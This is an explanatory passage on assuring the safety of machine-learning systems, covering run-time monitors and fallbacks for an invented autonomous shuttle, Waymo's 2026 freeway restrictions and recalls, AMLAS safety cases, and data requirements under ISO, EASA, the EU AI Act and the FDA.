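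Detecting that the right answers have changed requires correct labels, which arrive late. The shuttle has no automatic record of the pedestrians it misses, so people have to review recordings. If they check 500 pedestrians a week, they should find about 1.5 misses at the normal rate and three if the rate doubles, far too small a difference to notice in one week. After ten weeks they would expect 15 or 30 misses, which is a fairly clear difference. In a clinic, the outcome may take years to appear, and a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the event that would have shown the warning was right.

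The developers can get an earlier hint by counting how often the radar follows a person-sized object that the camera never detects. The count is a poor measure of the miss rate, but the reviewers could use a sudden rise to decide where to look first.

### Choosing a response

Detecting a problem makes the shuttle safer only if the shuttle then responds sensibly. The table lists its main options, which also apply when a sensor test or a file check fails.

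| Response | When it suits the shuttle | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use the last good data | The camera drops one or two frames | Someone steps out during the gap |
| Ignore one source | The lens is blurred but the radar works | The radar misses a person the camera would have found |
| Slow down | The scene is unfamiliar, or the alarm may be false | A vehicle behind brakes too late |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The detector is unreliable but the radar works | The shuttle brakes for harmless objects |
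| Stop | Both sensors fail, or fog forms during a trip | The shuttle blocks a junction |
| Hand over to a person | The shuttle has stopped and someone has to judge whether it can continue | The person misjudges the scene or doesn't answer |

The time available rules out some of these responses. Cloudflare's network can keep its last readable file until a good one arrives, but the shuttle travels 2.4 metres in three frames, so it can rely on an old image for only a fraction of a second. Slowing down gives the shuttle more time to respond. At 8 metres per second, it needs 20 metres to confirm a pedestrian and stop. At 4 metres per second, it needs only 6 metres, 2 while it confirms and 4 while it brakes.

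Whether stopping is safe depends on the vehicle and the place. The shuttle can stop safely on most streets, but not on a railway crossing. A descending air taxi cannot simply stop. Torens and colleagues suggest it could divert to another landing site, hover and look again, or request help from a pilot.

The harm from false alarms limits how strong the first response can be. With 225 false alarms for each real one, slowing down is worthwhile only if, on average, it prevents more than 225 times as much harm in a real alarm as it causes in a false one. A few seconds at half speed could easily meet that test, but an emergency stop might not, because it can throw a standing passenger to the floor. It therefore makes sense for the shuttle to slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists or a second monitor also raises one.

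### Switching to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance is an established design for using a complex function that nobody can fully verify. The function does the normal work while a monitor checks it, and a switch passes control to a simpler recovery function if the monitor detects a problem. Torens and colleagues describe the aviation standard for this design, ASTM F3269-21, and propose extending it so that the monitor checks the model's inputs as well as its outputs.

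The shuttle's recovery function could be a short program that brakes for any radar echo in its path. It has no learned parts, so engineers could test it thoroughly. But the shuttle has to switch to it early enough to stop. The shuttle needs 16 metres to brake from full speed and travels another 1.6 metres if the switch takes 0.2 seconds, so switching when an obstacle is 15 metres away is too late. The standard gives only general advice on where to put this switching boundary and leaves the details to the designer.

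If rain hovers around 10 mm an hour, a single limit at that rate could make the shuttle switch in and out of normal operation every few seconds, which engineers call chattering. The developers could prevent this by letting the shuttle resume only after rain has stayed below 8 mm an hour for ten minutes. Some designs might never let it resume during the same trip, which is more cautious but puts the shuttle out of service more often.

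The recovery function has risks too. Hofsäß and Holzapfel (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring of Flight Control with Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion*, point out that a backup flight controller performs worse, so switching to it because of a mere disturbance adds risk. A shuttle running on radar alone would likewise have trouble detecting pedestrians with weak radar echoes.

### Handing over to a person

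A person can often interpret a scene that a model can't, but needs time. In Pai's example, an aircraft taxis at 15.43 metres per second towards a no-entry sign that the system has to detect from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector to collect its images. The shuttle covers 24 metres in three seconds, which is more than its 20-metre detection distance, so a human can't be the fallback for a pedestrian that close.

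Handover also works only if the person is paying attention. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, and both long stretches without trouble and frequent false alarms make such lapses more likely. The person also takes control at a difficult moment, in conditions the system has just failed to handle.

In the drone tests, the design made the pilot the fallback. It called for a light to warn the pilot when the monitor rejected an image, and for a count of the images rejected in the previous 30 seconds. The pilot could also see the camera picture at all times. Torens and colleagues suggest adding earlier warnings as the aircraft approaches the edge of its ODD, to give the pilot time to prepare. Those warnings would help with height or speed, which change gradually, but would help less with a blurred lens, because the pilot would be judging the landing site from the same blurred picture.

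A remote operator of the shuttle would also have this problem, and might lose the connection. The shuttle should therefore start slowing down before it calls for help, and stop by itself if nobody answers within a few seconds.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions

An operator can also respond by restricting the conditions in which its whole fleet runs. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, did this repeatedly in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

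It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down was a sensible response to an uncertain detection, but the problem continued.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the Route 101 events caused no collisions or injuries. It then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. Its cars continued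 to serve ordinary streets, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covers eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo kept the vehicles off freeways as an interim remedy and was still working on a permanent one at the end of November.

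A ban on freeways excludes far more driving than a ban on closed lanes would, but Waymo can enforce it because a route planner needs only a map to avoid freeways. To stay out of closed lanes, the car would have to recognise closures, which it had sometimes failed to do. Waymo made a similar change for floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, and Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy.

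The summer report on construction zones leaves the field for the cause blank and doesn't mention training data. It describes the fault as failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. An out-of-distribution or error monitor might help a car that doesn't recognise a row of cones, but it would not help one that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else.

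California will lift its ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. Total freeway mileage would be weak evidence of that, because the incidents in the new recall began more than three months after freeway driving resumed in June. Closures, like the shuttle's wet nights, may make up a small share of driving but a large share of the risk, so the number of closures the cars have met and handled correctly is more useful.

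## Judging the evidence against standards and law

California has to decide what evidence would show that Waymo has corrected its cars' faults, and anyone who approves or buys a safety-critical AI system faces a similar decision. Assessors can rarely examine all the data. They usually work from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

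### From a hazard to a document

AMLAS, a method Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York, builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages. The developers first identify which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component, then turn them into requirements that a test can measure. The next three stages cover the data, the training, and verification on data the developers have not used. In the last stage, they test the component in the finished system and plan how to monitor it. Each stage produces documents, such as a log of how the developers obtained their data, and the safety argument links every claim to the documents that support it. An assessor can therefore start from one hazard, follow the argument, and ask for each supporting document.

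The links between the documents need as much checking as the documents themselves, and some links in the AMLAS paper's worked example are weak. The example replaces three requirements for a stop-sign detector, on missed signs, false signs and position, with a single average precision of at least 0.90. This score depends on how much the detector's box overlaps the labelled box in the image, so the developers have to connect it to the 1.2-metre limit on position errors. Paterson and colleagues would do this by showing that an overlap too poor for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, but that would prove only that the score is not needlessly strict. Safety depends on the reverse, that a sign placed more than 1.2 metres from its true position also fails the score.

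The example also requires equal numbers of every sign in the highway code. The data had too few of the signs that warn of particular animals, so the developers merged these signs into one class. This balances the numbers, but the detector can't learn to tell one animal sign from another. That may well be harmless, but the developers should explain why instead of leaving an assessor to discover the merger.

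### A chain for wet nights

For the invented shuttle, the hazard is hitting a pedestrian on a wet night because the detector missed them. Suppose the hazard analysis allows three wet-night misses for every 100,000 pedestrians the shuttle meets in all conditions. It meets about 3,000 of them on wet nights, so the detector may miss at most 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%.

| Link | What the safety case needs | What the developers have |
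|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle hits a pedestrian it failed to detect on a wet night | An entry in the hazard analysis |
| Performance requirement | The detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians on wet nights | A written requirement |
| Data requirement | At least 300 images for training, and about 3,000 independent ones for a test with no misses | 100 images in total |
| Evidence | A test result that puts the miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence | A miss rate of 4% |
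| Run-time check | A monitor that recognises a wet night and slows or stops the shuttle | No monitor for this condition |

The chain of evidence fails at its last three steps. If the detector's true miss rate were 0.1%, the probability of four misses in 100 images would be about four in a million, so the detector almost certainly fails its requirement. Testing more images would only give a more precise estimate of its miss rate.

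The 100 images are the only wet-night images in the dataset, so the assessor needs a list of which ones the developers used for training and which for testing. If they tested the detector on all of them, it should have had none to learn from. If they trained it on some, the 4% miss rate comes from a smaller test or from images the detector had already seen. A smaller test could mean as little as one miss in 25 images, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

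An ordinary wet night is within the existing monitor's limits of 10 mm of rain an hour and 5 lux, so it does not trigger an alarm.

Under AMLAS, developers return to an earlier stage when a test fails. Here they could collect more images and retrain, or remove wet nights from the ODD. Removing wet nights is quicker and reduces the shuttle's operation by 3%, but it still requires a monitor to detect wet roads. A rain gauge would not be enough, because it reads zero once the rain stops, while the road may stay wet for hours.

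A complete chain can still start from the wrong hazard. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate-cancer tool whose clinical use revealed a hazard its designers had not listed. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. A test that checked only the classification would have scored this as a success, which is why AMLAS also has developers review the requirements after release.

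### Voluntary guidance and aviation rules

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses when industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance is also voluntary, and covers any data on which safety depends, whether or not the system uses AI. Its users grade data by the risk an error would pose, and the grade determines how much checking they do.

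The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. The whole series has been published, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. According to Genorma's catalogue entries, Part 2 supplies measures of data quality (*prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*) and Part 4 gives guidance on labelling (*prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" (Genorma, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*). A supplier who claims to follow Part 3 may therefore have a well-run process but still have too few images of some conditions, such as wet nights.

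The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides the most detailed guidance on data in aviation. Under its concept paper on machine learning, applicants set requirements for the accuracy, resolution, labelling, integrity, origin, timeliness, completeness and representativeness of their data. They also need separate training, validation and test sets. EASA would require strict separation for critical functions but might allow some overlap between training and test data for less critical ones. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed.

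EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The proposal is not binding, so an applicant still has to agree with EASA on what evidence will be acceptable.

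SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing the aviation industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, aimed to publish it in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a supporting document due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, a supplier can claim only to have followed a particular draft.

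### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (European Commission, *Article 10*). Developers must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. They must also track where the data came from and how they labelled them, state what they assume the data measure, and identify any gaps that prevent compliance.

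Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to have the required characteristics, even if no single dataset does. Read literally, this could allow a developer to put every wet-night image in the training set and none in the test set. An assessor should therefore ask how many images of each condition are in each set.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Suppliers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, include measures against data poisoning in their defences. Article 15 alone does not require a separate accuracy figure for each condition, so the shuttle's developers could declare an overall miss rate of 0.295% without disclosing the rate on wet nights.

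These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, largely because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

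Only a few articles of the EU AI Act apply directly to road vehicles and aircraft, which fall under Section B of Annex I. Articles 10 and 15 will apply to them mainly through vehicle and aviation rules, whose drafters must take the Act's requirements into account.

The other exception is for existing designs. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. In 2029, a private clinic could therefore buy a new device whose training data never had to comply with Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

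### Medical devices in the United States

In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected and labelled their data, how they kept test data independent of training data, and how well the data represent the patients who will use the device. It also recommends that they report performance for relevant groups of patients, with the uncertainty in each result. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to persuade reviewers in another way.

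The FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to a model. The plan must cover how they will collect and test new data, so a hospital should ask which changes the plan allows before relying on tests of an earlier version.

### How much data is enough

A common complaint about these documents is that they call for "representative" data without setting a threshold for meeting that requirement. Without one, two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the shuttle's dataset, which rated as good on one of the German Aerospace Center's measures and poor on another. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify data requirements on safety grounds is still an open question. EASA's concept paper states that judging completeness takes several methods and expert judgement in each case. EASA suggests counting the data points for each combination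 of conditions, but sets no minimum.

A European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, may help. DIN, Germany's standards body, says on its project page *Artificial Intelligence* that the standard will define ways to measure representativeness and completeness, but it was still in development in July 2026. The outline in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) also covers poisoned data, poisoned labels and the independence of test data. Davenport, who leads the group writing the standard, wondered how anyone could standardise a legal phrase such as "strictly necessary". An agreed measure would let two assessors calculate the same number, but they would still have to decide whether that number was good enough.

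The usual reply is that the pass mark has to depend on the hazard. Schweighofer and colleagues base TÜV Austria's certification method on this idea. The method requires a statistical definition of the domain where the system will operate, a minimum performance level set according to risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain.

The shuttle example supports the reply, because no standard could have fixed in advance how many test images its camera needs. Suppose the shuttle brakes when either its camera or its radar detects someone, and the radar independently misses 5% of pedestrians on wet nights. The camera could then miss 2%, and the two together would miss only 0.1%. By the rule of three, about 150 images without a miss would support a 2% limit, compared with 3,000 if the camera had to meet the 0.1% limit alone. With the radar, the camera needs a twentieth of the test images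 for the same hazard on the same street.

However, the smaller test relies on the radar's 5% figure and on the two sensors failing independently, and both need their own evidence. Testing the sensors together on the same pedestrians would again take about 3,000 examples.

Tying the pass mark to the hazard also leaves two problems unsolved. First, it determines the size of the test set, but no formula gives the number of training images that will bring a detector's miss rate down to 0.1%, so developers have to find out by training it. Second, the developers usually write the hazard analysis themselves. If they had allowed 150 wet-night misses per 100,000 pedestrians instead of three, the limit would be 5%, and the measured 4% would appear to pass.

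The complaint is therefore right about the wording, but a universal number would be too strict for a camera that counts passengers and too lax for one that decides when to brake. A better rule would require developers to derive their own number from the hazard, have it independently reviewed, and record it before they see any test results. Article 10 doesn't explicitly require this, but its duty to identify data gaps gives an assessor good grounds to ask for it, since nobody can identify a gap without deciding how much data is enough.

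### Faults that auditors find

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has audited several AI systems already in use. Schweighofer and colleagues name four common faults: data leakage, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of controls for drift.

A poorly defined domain makes the other faults harder to find. If the shuttle's developers had written only that it runs "in normal town traffic", nobody could tell whether wet nights were missing from the data or whether a wet winter counted as drift. Leakage raises test scores, so an unusually good result is a reason to look more closely at how the developers separated the training data from the test data.

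Auditors can test a system against a company's own criteria before the European standards are complete. TÜV Austria, for example, bases its criteria on the AI Act. But Schweighofer and colleagues noted in September 2025 that no detailed official scheme for assessing compliance existed yet. A buyer should therefore treat a certificate based on such criteria as one auditor's findings about one version of a system.

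### When a supplier won't disclose the training data

A hospital that builds an advice tool on a general-purpose language model usually can't inspect the data behind it. AMLAS offers limited help, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples.

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to give technical documentation to developers who build on the model. The summary can show a buyer what kinds of source the company used, but not whether the data included a particular false claim about a drug. Article 25 will also require the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the 2026 amendments add fines for breaches. A buyer can negotiate such an agreement now and include the statement about known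 compromised data that the NSA recommends.

The buyer can also test what the model does. The hospital's clinicians could write 600 new cases that reflect its own patients, keep them private, and bar the supplier from training on them. If the model gave no harmful answer in 600 independent cases, the hospital could be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers on similar cases was below about 0.5%. If the model did much better on published questions of the same difficulty, it might have seen those questions in training.

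These results apply only to the version the hospital tested. A supplier can change a model without changing its name, so the contract should require notice of changes and let the hospital keep using the old version while it repeats the tests.

Testing can't replace everything disclosure would provide. Showing that harmful answers occur less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 test cases with no harmful answers, and even those would probably not include a backdoor's trigger. A few hundred good results can justify using a model to draft text that a doctor checks against the original records, but they are far too few to justify letting the same model prescribe by itself.

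### Signs of weak evidence

Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation in some cases, and the document in the second column should settle whether it does.

| Sign | Document to request |
|---|---|
| The supplier gives one overall accuracy figure | The test report, with errors and independent examples counted separately for each operating condition |
| The ODD contains phrases such as "normal weather" | The ODD with measurable limits, and the review in which experts checked it for missing conditions |
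| The supplier calls the data "representative" without a target | The justification for the data requirements, dated before the tests |
| The test score is surprisingly high | The list of patients, streets or recording dates in the training and test sets |
| Nobody mentions label errors | The instructions to annotators, and the results of an independent second check |
| The supplier can't say where some of the data came from | The provenance log and the signed list of file hashes |
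| The supplier tested the model only on its own computers | The results of repeating the tests on the hardware and software in the finished product |
| A monitor exists, but nobody knows how well it works | Its missed alarms and its false alarms per hour, with the planned response to each alarm |
| The certificate is older than the current model | The change log, and the test results for the exact version on sale |
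| The supplier claims to comply with ED-324 before its publication | The draft it used, and a list of the requirements it did not meet |
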